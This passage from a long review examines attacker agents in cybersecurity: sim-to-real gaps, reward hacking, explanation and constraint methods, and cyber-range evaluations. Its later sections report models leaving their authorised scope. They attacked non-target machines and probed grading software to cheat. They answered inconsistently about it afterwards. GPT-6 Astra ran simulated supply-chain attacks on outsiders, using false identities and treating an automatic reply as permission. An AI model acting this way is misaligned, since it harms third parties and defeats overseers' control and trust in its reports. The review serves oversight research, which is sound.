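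In a second simulator, NetSecGame, a random agent won 0.2% of attempts and a policy without the translation layer won 13.5%. With the layer, the policy won 47.4%, down from 99.1% in CyberWheel. Saika and colleagues then added a trained component that makes observations from the two simulators look alike. This version won 60.5% in CyberWheel and 45.2% in NetSecGame. The drop was smaller mainly because the policy did worse in CyberWheel, and it did no better in NetSecGame, though Saika and colleagues present the smaller drop as evidence that the component learned something more general.

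In CyberBattleSim, where the task was to take over eight machines in a chain, the policy needed the component. With the translation layer alone, it took over none and almost always chose to do nothing, because the same position in its input had different meanings in CyberWheel and CyberBattleSim. With the component added, it succeeded in all 20 attempts, though this result is still compatible with a true success rate of about 86%. A chain without branches also gives an agent little opportunity to find an unexpected route.

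The last test used emulation, in which virtual machines run real software and an exploit has to work against it. Saika and colleagues compared the mix of actions in their transferred policies with that of a policy running on the emulator. Their measure of difference, which is 0 for identical mixes, fell from 0.111 for the original policy to 0.087 and 0.085 for two transferred ones. They describe these results as strong behavioural similarity.

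The measure is based only on how often a policy uses each of five types of action. It leaves out the order of the actions and the machines they target, so two policies could score 0 while attacking entirely different machines. Saika and colleagues report no success rate on the emulated machines and leave full emulation to future work. Simon and colleagues treat transfer to emulated and real networks as a separate question. None of the attacker agents in these studies has a measured success rate on a real network.

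### The gap between simulator and network

The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between a simulator and the system it imitates. Hicks and colleagues divide it into two parts. The *virtualisation gap* is the difference between the simulated network, including its machines, users and opponents, and the real one. The *modelling gap* arises when designers turn the network into a reinforcement learning problem, with a list of observations, a list of actions and a single number for the reward. Even a perfect copy of the network would leave the modelling gap. Hicks and colleagues write about defence, but an attacker agent needs the same kinds of simulation and modelling.

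Time is one example of the gap between simulators and real networks. In a simulator, each action takes one step, and nothing else happens until it finishes. On a real network, hundreds of processes run at once, and messages arrive late or out of order. Applying a discount factor at every step usually means treating all steps as if they took the same time, but a scan can take much longer than a login attempt.

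McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of deep reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, found that changing who moves first can sharply lower a trained defender's score. They used a simulated network of 13 machines in which a learned defender faces a scripted attacker and the best possible score is 0. A defender that always moved first in training scored −17.2 when it moved first in the test, and −72.7 when the attacker moved first and nothing else about the network changed.

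Changing the opponent hurt performance even more. Defenders trained against an attacker that headed straight for the most important server scored −19.0 against it, but −104.1 against an attacker that tried to take over the whole network on the way. An attacker agent trained without an opponent has had no chance to learn to deal with one, so its test results poorly predict what it will do when an administrator starts disconnecting machines.

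McFadden and colleagues also tested an attacking system that looks for a common kind of flaw in web applications. Agents trained only on applications without input filtering found 88.7% of the flaws in similar applications, but 29.8% in applications that filtered input. Training on both kinds raised the share found in applications that filtered input to 41.1%.

Hicks and colleagues warn that agents may learn from *simulator artefacts*, features that exist only because of the simulator's design, and then behave poorly and unpredictably on a real system. The preference for the seventh machine that Simon and colleagues found in 2025 probably came from such an artefact.

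### Worthless rewards and inaction

*Reward hacking* means collecting reward in a way that defeats its purpose. McFadden and colleagues give the example of a defender that locks every account on a network, which might score well for preventing intrusions but would stop everyone from working. They discuss the problem in general terms and do not measure it in an attacker agent. Schwartz, Simon and Saika do not report an agent in their experiments that earned points by repeating something useless.

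One reason is that NASim's designers made this difficult. Every action loses the agent points, it receives the bonus for discovering a machine only once, and repeating a successful action changes nothing.

In NASimJax, each scan loses 1 point and earns 1 for each new machine, so a scan that reveals five machines gains 4 points. If the discovery bonus applied every time a scan found a machine, not just the first time, an agent that repeated this scan for all 500 steps would collect 2,000 points, ignoring the discount factor. An agent that completed the task would earn about 300, since a 40-machine network contains six sensitive machines on average, worth 50 points each. Success also ends the attempt, so an agent trained on the faulty reward would have good reason to avoid succeeding.

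This mistake would be easy to spot because the agent would do nothing but scan. A subtler mistake might add a few pointless actions to an otherwise successful attack. Success rates alone would not reveal these actions, and total reward alone might even show an improvement.

Agents can also behave uselessly without exploiting the reward. The policy that did nothing in CyberBattleSim had misread its input and earned almost no reward. One of Schwartz's agents, which stored its estimates in a table, succeeded in 90% of attempts on the easiest layout, compared with 97% for random choice. Schwartz suspected that occasional random moves during the test had left it stuck in situations it had rarely encountered in training. In both cases the agent failed because its situation was unfamiliar, and a better reward would not have helped.

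### Faults in the published research

McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 and looked for 11 methodological faults. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently and chose the milder judgement when in doubt. Every paper had at least two of the faults, fully or in part, and the average was 5.8.

| Fault identified by McFadden and colleagues | Papers affected, fully or partly |
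|---|---|
| No clear evidence that training had settled on a stable policy | 71% |
| Missing training settings | 68% |
| Too little analysis of variation between training runs | 67% |
| Hidden information treated as if the agent could see it | 61% |
| Incomplete description of the states, actions, rewards or their effects | 59% |
| No adequate allowance for a changing environment | 55% |
| Unclear whether the learned policy or the set-up produced the gains | 50% |
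| Weak justification for using deep reinforcement learning | 44% |
| Oversimplified training and test environment | 41% |
| Learning problem that misrepresents the security task | 35% |
| Assumptions that real use could not satisfy | 29% |

Only six of the 66 papers concern penetration testing, and the review does not list the faults found in each paper. The percentages therefore describe the wider field and may not hold for attacker agents. The reviewers selected papers that appeared in leading venues or had many citations, so less prominent work could well be worse. Several of the reviewers also contributed to the paper by Hicks and colleagues, so the review and that paper are not fully independent criticisms.

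The first and third faults in the table are probably the most serious for anticipating what an agent will do. If training stops before a policy has settled, a little more training might change the agent's behaviour. If researchers train only one agent, they cannot tell whether its behaviour is typical of the method or specific to that run. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs, and preferably 20 or more. The 2025 study by Simon and colleagues meets the minimum. It also reports its settings, accounts for information hidden from the agent and shows how performance changed during training. Its main weakness is the small, static network.

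### Measuring surprise with a fixed list of actions

Hicks and colleagues write that reinforcement learning could let agents learn "potentially novel strategies" for defending networks, beyond those that people have designed, but they do not test this. To test the equivalent claim about an attacker agent, researchers would have to record the routes they expect before training it. They could ask experienced penetration testers to predict the agent's route, or use a conventional planning program to list the efficient routes through a small network. After training, they could count how many of the agent's routes had not been predicted. None of the experiments described here included such a comparison, so their success rates are not evidence that the agents were inventive.

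An attacker agent cannot add to its list of actions, so even such a test could find only new choices and orderings of known actions. In the 2025 simulator, the list has 12 actions for each machine: four scans, four exploits and four ways of gaining more privileges. Simon and colleagues found two odd habits, never scanning and favouring the seventh machine, and both concern which of these actions an agent uses and where.

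A fixed list of actions can still be too long for anyone to read. Palmer and colleagues describe an agent that manages a firewall by filling in six fields, including two network addresses and a port number. Even on a fairly small network, these combine into thousands of possible actions. The designers would approve the form of the rule without considering every version of it, so the agent might block an address none of them had thought about.

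The simulator also fixes what each action can do. This second limit disappears on a real network, where an exploit may crash a service or set off an alarm. Saika and colleagues mention delayed results as another practical obstacle. A policy that treats a late result as a failure may attack the same machine again, although it never did so in the simulator, where results always arrived immediately.

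## Attempts to explain and limit a trained policy

Developers of an opaque attacker agent can try to find out why it makes its choices, or they can restrict those choices without understanding them. Researchers have tried both, but often on agents that defend a network, play games or drive simulated cars, so those results are only indirect evidence about attacker agents.

### Watching a policy form

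The developers of a value-based agent can log its value estimates as they change during training. Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Black Box*, used such logs to follow attacker agents in CyberBattleSim. Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, led the study, which covers four simulated networks:

| Network | Nodes | Nodes the agent can exploit | Action with the highest value late in training |
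|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | 12 | 9 | Check whether a machine runs Linux |
| Short chain | 22 | 12 | Crack a password store |
| Medium chain | 100 | 70 | Crack a password store |
| Long chain | 500 | 350 | Check whether a machine runs Windows |

The capture-the-flag network has several routes. In a chain, each captured machine gives access to the next, so the long chain has more steps than the short one but no more routes.

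Goel and colleagues compared six attackers and chose deep Q-learning for most of the study, then repeated two experiments with proximal policy optimisation. In the first few episodes (complete attempts), the deep Q-learning agent valued all actions about equally. After 25 to 40 episodes, it valued one action more highly than the others.

The researchers interpret the result on the long chain as a sensible strategy of looking around before attacking. The estimates fit that interpretation but do not establish it. When the researchers trained the second kind of agent on the same chain, it came to favour connecting to a Git service, which stores program code. The logs show this preference but not the reason for it, which people have to infer. The researchers describe it at one point as a preference for a critical action and later as a symptom of the policy's collapse. Their introduction gives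 the same action as an example of one that can raise the reward without advancing the attack.

Anyone monitoring the agent's *policy entropy* could have spotted the collapse before the reward dropped. Policy entropy is high when a policy spreads its probability over many actions and zero when it always picks the same one. The agent's entropy stayed high for 18 episodes, then fell almost to zero by episode 25, while the reward was still improving. The reward dropped afterwards and never recovered. From episode 28 until training ended at episode 50, the agent's preferred action was always the Git connection.

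Deep Q-learning stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. A common training aid, *prioritised experience replay*, repeats a step more often if the agent's value estimate for it was badly wrong. With the settings in this study, a step with eight times the error comes up about 3.5 times as often. On the 100-node and 500-node chains, this made learning less stable and lowered the final reward, although developers usually expect it to speed up learning. The errors also stayed high for longer. Goel and colleagues conclude that the agent kept relearning from surprising but short-lived events after these had stopped being useful. They rule out poor settings as the cause, but this is less secure because they report only one group of settings.

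They also added simulated defenders to the capture-the-flag network. One defender kept resetting captured machines, which cut the reward to about 60–70% of its usual level and kept the agent's estimates from settling. Another twice disabled the agent's best action. The first time, the error in the agent's estimates rose about sevenfold but the reward dipped only briefly, so a supervisor watching the reward would have had little sign that the agent was changing tactics. By the second time, the agent's best action was connecting to the Git service, which had a consistently negative value in the experiment without a defender. A supervisor relying on those earlier estimates would have dismissed that action.

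Some of the other results are less revealing. Goel and colleagues split each attack at the point where the agent controls half the network and find a higher cumulative reward after that point than before. The agent earns its reward by capturing machines, so its total will usually be higher once it has captured more of them.

An auditor with these logs could see when an agent settled on a tactic and stopped exploring, and could then ask for further tests. Developers have to save the logs during training because the finished weights do not contain this history.

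Auditors can also study a trained agent from the outside. In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) examined two agents that defend a simulated network against scripted attackers. They simplified the description of the network and the list of actions, then tracked what each action changed. Certain important actions were between 40% and 99% ineffective. This kind of audit can reveal wasted or harmful steps without access to the weights, but it does not explain why the policy takes them.

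### Attributing a choice to its inputs

Feature attribution estimates how much each part of an agent's input contributed to a choice. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how researchers apply SHAP, a popular attribution method, to policies. SHAP approximates the *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory. To calculate this value exactly, an analyst adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages the change each one makes.

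Suppose an agent's probability of trying an exploit is 10% with no information. It rises to 50% if a scan has found a vulnerable service, to 20% if the agent already has a user account, and to 90% if both are true. The scan result adds 40 percentage points when it is added first and 70 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 55. The user account adds 10 or 40, which averages 25. The two values add up to the full rise of 80 points. With a hundred features there are too many combinations to try, so SHAP uses a sample of them.

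An auditor could use attribution to catch a policy that relies on the wrong information. For instance, in the 2025 experiment in which agents learned to head for the seventh machine, attribution might have shown that a machine's position in the list influenced the choice more than anything the agent had discovered on that machine.

An attribution can be correct and still explain very little. When Goel and colleagues applied SHAP to an agent that preferred checking for Linux, they found that late in training, the success of an earlier check contributed most to the decision to check again. This doesn't explain why success should lead the agent to repeat the check. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies a general cause of such gaps, which is that existing attribution methods mostly address single predictions, while an agent's decisions depend on one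 another over time. An agent may take over an unimportant machine because of what it expects to reach five steps later, but the method only divides credit for that decision among the agent's current inputs.

A developer with an interest in passing an audit could also use attribution to mislead the auditor. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people can manipulate methods of this kind to produce false explanations.

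A language-model agent can write out its reasoning in ordinary words, but the network generates that text just as it generates the agent's commands, so the text is not a complete record of why the agent acted.

### Copying the policy into a decision tree

A *decision tree* is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. For example, if a scan has found a vulnerable service, the tree might choose the exploit for it. To copy a policy into a tree, researchers run the policy, record its action in each situation, and fit a tree that makes the same choices. A small mistake can take the tree into situations the original policy never reached. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) deals with this by also collecting the situations the tree reaches and training it to choose the policy's action there.

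*Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (2021) provides the best example from cybersecurity, using a surrogate tree to explain the policy of an agent that defends a computer network. The network has 45 machines, divided into four sections of ten workstations and one server each, plus a separate server that holds the protected data. The top three layers of the tree show that the agent continually scans the first section in most cases, and cleans a workstation only after detecting malware. A supervisor could question both behaviours without knowing anything about neural networks.

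Larger trees are harder to read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) copies policies with 50 inputs into decision trees, for a task outside cybersecurity. A tree with at most 15 tests on the path to any action has about 1,800 tests in total, and one with at most 20 has about 4,200. That is too many to read in practice, but software can search the tree for branches that end in a forbidden action.

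Researchers can prune a decision tree, as in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), but the smaller tree may lose the rare branches that an auditor most needs to see.

The tree also only approximates the policy. Its *fidelity* is the share of test situations in which it chooses the same action as the policy. If errors are independent, a tree with 95% fidelity matches every step of a 20-step attack only about 36% of the time, and one with 99% fidelity about 82% of the time. An auditor who finds a suspicious branch should therefore test the original policy in that situation, and the absence of such a branch doesn't prove that the policy is safe.

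### Whether explanations help people predict

If an explanation makes an attacker agent more predictable, people who have it should predict the agent's next action better than people who don't. Goel and colleagues did not test this. In their own comparison, they rate their method "high" for diagnostic value and SHAP "low", but they acknowledge that they have not yet validated the method with practitioners.

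Outside cybersecurity, experiments of this kind with human participants have had mixed results. *RACCER* (2023), the most relevant, tests *counterfactual explanations*, which show how a situation would have to differ for the agent to act differently. Participants saw explanations of the agent's choices in ten game situations, then predicted its actions in ten more without explanations. Those who had seen RACCER's explanations predicted better than those who had seen an older type of counterfactual. The study compared two kinds of explanation, so it does not show how much either one helps compared with watching the agent.

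Understanding a failure over several steps seems to be harder. In *ACTER* (2024), participants saw examples of car crashes in a driving simulator and chose an action that would have prevented them. One group's explanations showed which earlier action to change and what to do instead, while the other group's left out the alternative. The first group chose correctly in 42.59% of cases and the second in 42.22%.

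Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, gave 124 people different explanations of an agent in a simple strategy game. Some saw which parts of the screen influenced the agent, some saw which kinds of future reward it expected, and others saw both or neither. Only those who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither.

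The participants in the last two experiments were not experts, so specialists might do better with the same explanations. But specialists would face a harder task, because a network attack has more options and more hidden information than these games. None of these studies tests whether an explanation helps a person predict an attacker agent.

### Putting a budget on harm

Ordinary reinforcement learning combines everything the designers want in a single reward. *Constrained reinforcement learning* keeps a separate account of harm. Each step has a cost c as well as a reward r, and the designers set a limit d. Following the definition in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022), with both totals discounted, training looks for a policy that solves this problem:

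maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

E stands for the average over many attempts. Designers can add further costs, each with its own limit.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) explains that, in practice, training usually turns the limit back into a penalty. It maximises the reward minus λ times the cost and adjusts λ during training, raising it while the average cost exceeds d, so the designers don't have to guess the right penalty for each network. In the earlier example, λ would rise until the shortcut through the third party's server no longer increased the reward after the penalty was subtracted.

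The first weakness is that the limit applies only to listed costs, so a third party whom the designers overlooked is no safer than under an ordinary reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) adds that harm can be hard to quantify. Adding up a cost for each step may also fail to measure harm if the agent's description of its situation is incomplete. The paper instead proposes training a model on sequences labelled safe or unsafe, which shifts the problem to choosing and labelling the examples.

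The second weakness is that the constraint limits only an average. Suppose touching the third party's server counts as 1 and the limit is 0.05. The permitted route earned 78.29 and the shortcut 88.1, so the best policy takes the shortcut in 5% of operations, which raises its average return to about 78.78. This policy meets the constraint exactly, but each shortcut is still an intrusion into the third party's server. Discounting loosens the limit further. If γ is 0.9, a forbidden act that comes after 20 other steps counts as only about 0.12, so a limit of 0.2 would allow it every time.

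The designers could set d to zero, but the average would still be calculated only from simulated networks, so a harm that never occurs in training may still occur on a real network.

*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) applied constraints to five cooperating defenders in a simulated business network with nine sections. A defender can clear an infected machine by restoring it, but the machine is offline during the restoration. Silva allowed 50 restorations per attempt, 10 responses without visible evidence of an attack, and 20 changes to the firewall. Agents without constraints averaged between 311 and 430 restorations and exceeded the limit in every attempt.

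One constrained version averaged 15.5 restorations and exceeded the limit in 0.3% of attempts (about 2 in 600). This large improvement came partly from learning and partly from a rule for what to do when the budget runs out. A more elaborate version exceeded the limit in 13.8% of attempts (about 83 in 600), but its average of 48.2 restorations was within the limit, so a supervisor who looked only at the average would have thought that it complied.

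Silva describes the technique as a practical way to enforce budgets, not as a proof that the agents will respect them. It helps auditors mainly because the budgets are explicit numbers, so anyone with the record of an attempt can count the restorations and check whether the agents stayed within budget.

### Blocking actions and proving properties

An *action mask* blocks actions outright by changing their scores before the policy turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose three actions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and so probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. To block the first, the software replaces its score with a huge negative number, and the probabilities of the other two rise to about 73% and 27%. *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency* (2024) uses a mask in a simulated industrial network to stop a defender from starting a second action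 on a machine before the first finishes.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) compares masks, which block invalid actions, with penalties for choosing them in a strategy game. Masks worked equally well on small and large maps, while penalties became less effective as the number of invalid actions grew. When the researchers removed the mask after training, the agents began to choose invalid actions, more often on larger maps. An agent always trained with a mask has no reason to learn to avoid the actions it blocks, so developers who use a mask for safety have to keep it in place during the operation.

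A more flexible approach is to check each action before the agent carries it out. *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee, 2021) adds a solver to a defender's decision loop to check whether its choices satisfy written safety and security requirements. This can cover conditions too complicated for a fixed list, but people still have to write the requirements, and the solver needs accurate information about the network.

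Formal verification aims to prove before launch that a policy has a given property for every input in a set range. For an attacker agent, the property might be that it never prefers an exploit on a machine marked as outside the *authorised scope*, which is the set of systems, actions and times that the responsible people have permitted. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) argues that such proofs are necessary because testing alone cannot rule out rare failures, but notes that they become harder as policies grow.

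Neural network policies are hard to verify because their units can be active or inactive in so many combinations. A common type of unit either passes a signal on or outputs zero, so even a small policy with two layers of 64 such units has up to 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, patterns. Verification software can avoid checking them all by calculating the range of values that each unit can produce, but these ranges may be too wide to show whether the policy meets a requirement. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, then 2x − 2x is always 0, but software that treats the two terms as unrelated calculates a range of −2 to 2. When a range is too wide, the software has to split the problem into smaller cases or stop without an answer.

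Masks have been used on much larger problems in this field than verification has. Simon and colleagues used one with their 640-action agents, though its purpose was to make training easier. None of the studies described here verifies a neural attacker policy of any size. An alternative is to verify a decision tree copied from the neural policy, such as those mentioned above with 50 inputs and thousands of questions. The proof applies to the tree, so it protects people only if the tree replaces the neural policy in the operation.

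Even a successful proof depends on the information the agent receives. If someone wrongly marks a hospital's server as part of the target, the agent can attack it without violating the proven property. A proof about a whole sequence of steps would also need an accurate model of how the network responds to each step.

### How far the methods answer the three questions

Limits on an agent's actions are more useful than explanations for anticipating what it will do, although neither action masks nor constrained training identifies its next step. Masks can rule out listed actions, even when there are hundreds of them. Constrained training gives an estimate of how often listed harms will occur, but only for networks like those in the simulator.

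Among the explanation methods, the logs of Goel and colleagues cover the largest network, which has 500 nodes but is a single chain. The logs show how a preference developed during training. Attribution and decision trees give more information about a particular choice, but their explanations are partial and may be wrong. These explanations might therefore fall short of the interpretability that legal scholars seek for weapons, for instance in *Algorithmic fog of war*, which is mainly about robots.

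Reconstructing an operation depends mostly on the logs that the tool keeps while it runs. Defenders without access to those logs can sometimes infer the steps from their effects. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Neema and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to do this on a simulated network of 13 machines. The model inferred the attacker's action and target at each step from the defender's own action and what the defender saw before and after. It identified both correctly 95% of the time for an attacker heading straight for the main server, and 78% of the time for one that wandered through the network. Both attackers followed scripts, and the model learned from 10,000 examples of each, using correct answers from the simulator that investigators of a real intrusion would not have.

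## Tests of language-model agents on practice networks

A reinforcement-learning attacker chooses from a list of actions its developers wrote, so they can block the forbidden ones. A language-model agent writes its own commands, so no such list exists. Evaluators test it on a cyber range, a closed practice network of real or emulated machines, where they give it an objective and record what it does. Some tests measure whether it reaches the objective, and others count how often it leaves the authorised scope along the way.

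### Rewarding a captured flag

A language model gets most of its knowledge of networks and software from pre-training, the stage in which it learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, developers give the model exercises whose answers a program can check, and reward it for correct answers. Capture-the-flag exercises suit this well because the model has to find a hidden string, and a program can check whether the string it submits is right. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, which covers 81 papers, researchers now use these exercises both to train hacking agents and to test them.

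One common training method compares several attempts at the same exercise. Suppose a model makes four attempts and only one finds the flag. If finding the flag scores 1 and failing scores 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below. Training makes the commands in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all four fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that exercise.

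Rewarding a model for getting the flag can teach it to take shortcuts. Suppose an exercise is too hard for the model, but in one attempt it gets the flag by reading it from the program that checks the answers. That attempt then receives all the credit. When a model cannot yet solve an exercise as intended, its only successes are shortcuts, and training reinforces them unless the developers notice and withhold the reward.

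*Pentest-R1* uses this method in its second stage, adding small rewards for commands that run and deductions for those that fail. None of these rewards depends on whose machine a command touches. That does no harm in an isolated exercise with no outsiders, but it is the same omission as in the reward that ignored the third party's server.

The researchers tested their model before and after training, on two sets of tasks that were separate from the training exercises. They counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded:

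| Version of the model | AutoPenBench (33 tasks) | Cybench (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 3 |
| Imitation of expert solutions only | 1 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same expert solutions | 3 | 5 |
| Both stages of reinforcement learning | 8 | 6 |

The second and third rows are the most informative comparison, because those two versions learned from the same material by different methods. Their results differ by only two tasks in each set, which could be luck. The rise from 1 to 8 is less likely to be. All of these results are far below those of the leading models of 2026, but they show that reinforcement learning added ability to a model that already had some.

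AutoPenBench also divides each task into the intermediate stages that its designers expected. The share of these stages that the model completed rose only slightly, from 29.7% to 33.4%, while the number of full solutions rose from one to eight. The trained model may have become better at finishing tasks it had started. It may also have found routes that the designers had not listed, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. A supervisor would want to know which happened but could not tell from the scores.

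The survey claims that this kind of training lets agents discover attack strategies that nobody had documented. Success rates alone are weak evidence for that because, as the survey warns, pass-or-fail scores cannot distinguish real ability from a good fit to a particular benchmark. One benchmark it lists, CTFusion, detected 71 cases in which models had memorised material, and success dropped by 29% without them.

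### Ranges with and without a planned route

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs much longer tests. Its range The Last Ones simulates an intrusion into a company's network. The complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10, a figure that also appears in Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 2 completions in 10 attempts, and AISI later put the figure at 3 of 10.

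Ten attempts are too few to distinguish models with similar success rates. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable and completed the range nine times between them, their totals would still differ by at least three about 37% of the time. The results do show that some models can complete a long attack without help, though not reliably.

The designers of such a range plant at least one route through it, so they can describe a successful attack before the test begins. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes AISI's next range, Zero Energy, as having "no intentionally planted route to compromise". An American security company helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The agents started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the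 Windows systems in the range's research division.

AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but by December two had succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that ran to the end, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. The typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

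The evaluators also failed to anticipate part of the route. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones, which gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. Specialists had spent five months building this network and knew much more about it than an attacker using an agent would know about a stranger's network.

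Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI's description of the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges, and an attacker agent with a fixed list of actions cannot do it. A dozen successes in a row make it easy to forecast that GPT-6.2 Astra will take over this network, but they do not show which tool it will build next. This is close to Vingean uncertainty, in a system that has not yet shown general superhuman ability.

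The test conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Protective software ran on the machines, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to alarms. AISI had also turned off one group of Windows defences because they worked badly in the test set-up. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users, which is unusual for a company today. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the result did not prove that a model could evade a capable security team, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British business networks unaided.

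### Counting actions outside the scope

An agent can complete a range with or without touching anything it shouldn't, so a supervisor can learn little about its conduct from its success rate. AISI measured conduct separately in its shorter hacking exercises. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as going outside a task's scope, or breaking an explicit rule, to reach the goal by a shortcut. AISI used a language model to flag such attempts in the record of each run. The model probably missed some, so AISI treats the results as minimum figures.

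Every model sometimes cheated without being prompted to. The Decoder reports that, in 475 runs of each model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If the runs were independent, each figure has a margin of error of two to three percentage points. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview is therefore probably real, but the three OpenAI models' rates are too close to rank.

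The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, and probed the evaluation software for the answer. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation system. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The designers had not foreseen this step or the fault in the exercise that led to it.

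AISI could reconstruct these runs because it had recorded the commands, but the runs were harder to explain. When AISI later asked the models about suspicious actions, their answers did not consistently acknowledge the actions, and described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. In some runs, the reasoning addressed whether an action would be cheating, and the model took the action anyway.

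Cheating can also distort measurements of ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In June 2026 its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours, when runs with cheating counted as failures, to more than 270, when they counted as successes. The lower estimate is more relevant to whether the model can carry out a long operation by permitted means, and the higher one to how much it might get done by any means, though a shortcut that works on an evaluator's software may not exist on a real network.

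### The simulated supply-chain attacks

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reports a test of more serious conduct. Agents in several earlier evaluations had attacked real outsiders while trying to complete an exercise, and AISI wanted to know whether GPT-6 Astra would do the same. AISI instructed the model only to complete a cyber evaluation. Another language model simulated the entire environment, generating a response to each command, so no real system was involved. AISI tested the model before its public release and turned off its cyber classifiers, the separate filters meant to block this kind of activity.

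A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target trusts. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack against out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. The 29.2% includes only completed attacks, so the share of runs with some unsanctioned activity may be higher. GPT-6 Astra created false identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects.

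These instructions left some room for misunderstanding, so AISI rewrote them to put everything off limits except a list of local systems. GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed an attack on a simulated internet target (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026), and unclear wording cannot explain those cases.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models ever did. No person was there to answer, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Asking first only protects outsiders if a person answers and the agent waits for that person's approval.

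The main limitation, in AISI's view, is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behavior. A model might attack more freely where nothing seems real, or behave better because it appears to be under test. A simulated success also shows only what the model attempted, not whether the attack would have worked against real developers. But simulation cannot explain the earlier incidents, which included AISI's own exercise with a live internet connection.

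OpenAI reached a different verdict. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a document about the model's abilities and risks, describes it as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. One of OpenAI's tests, which Socket quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reverses AISI's ranking of the two models:

| Measured conduct | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
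|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating in AISI's hacking exercises | 11.4% | 12.6% | – |
| Completed supply-chain attack in AISI's simulation | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Going beyond the authorised target in OpenAI's test | – | 48% | 0% |

Both rankings could be right. AISI designed its scenarios around a particular kind of attack that had already happened, and a model can get worse in those scenarios while improving in most others. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the favourable result, but AISI's test is deliberately narrow. A supervisor could not assume that either figure for GPT-6 Astra applies to every operation.

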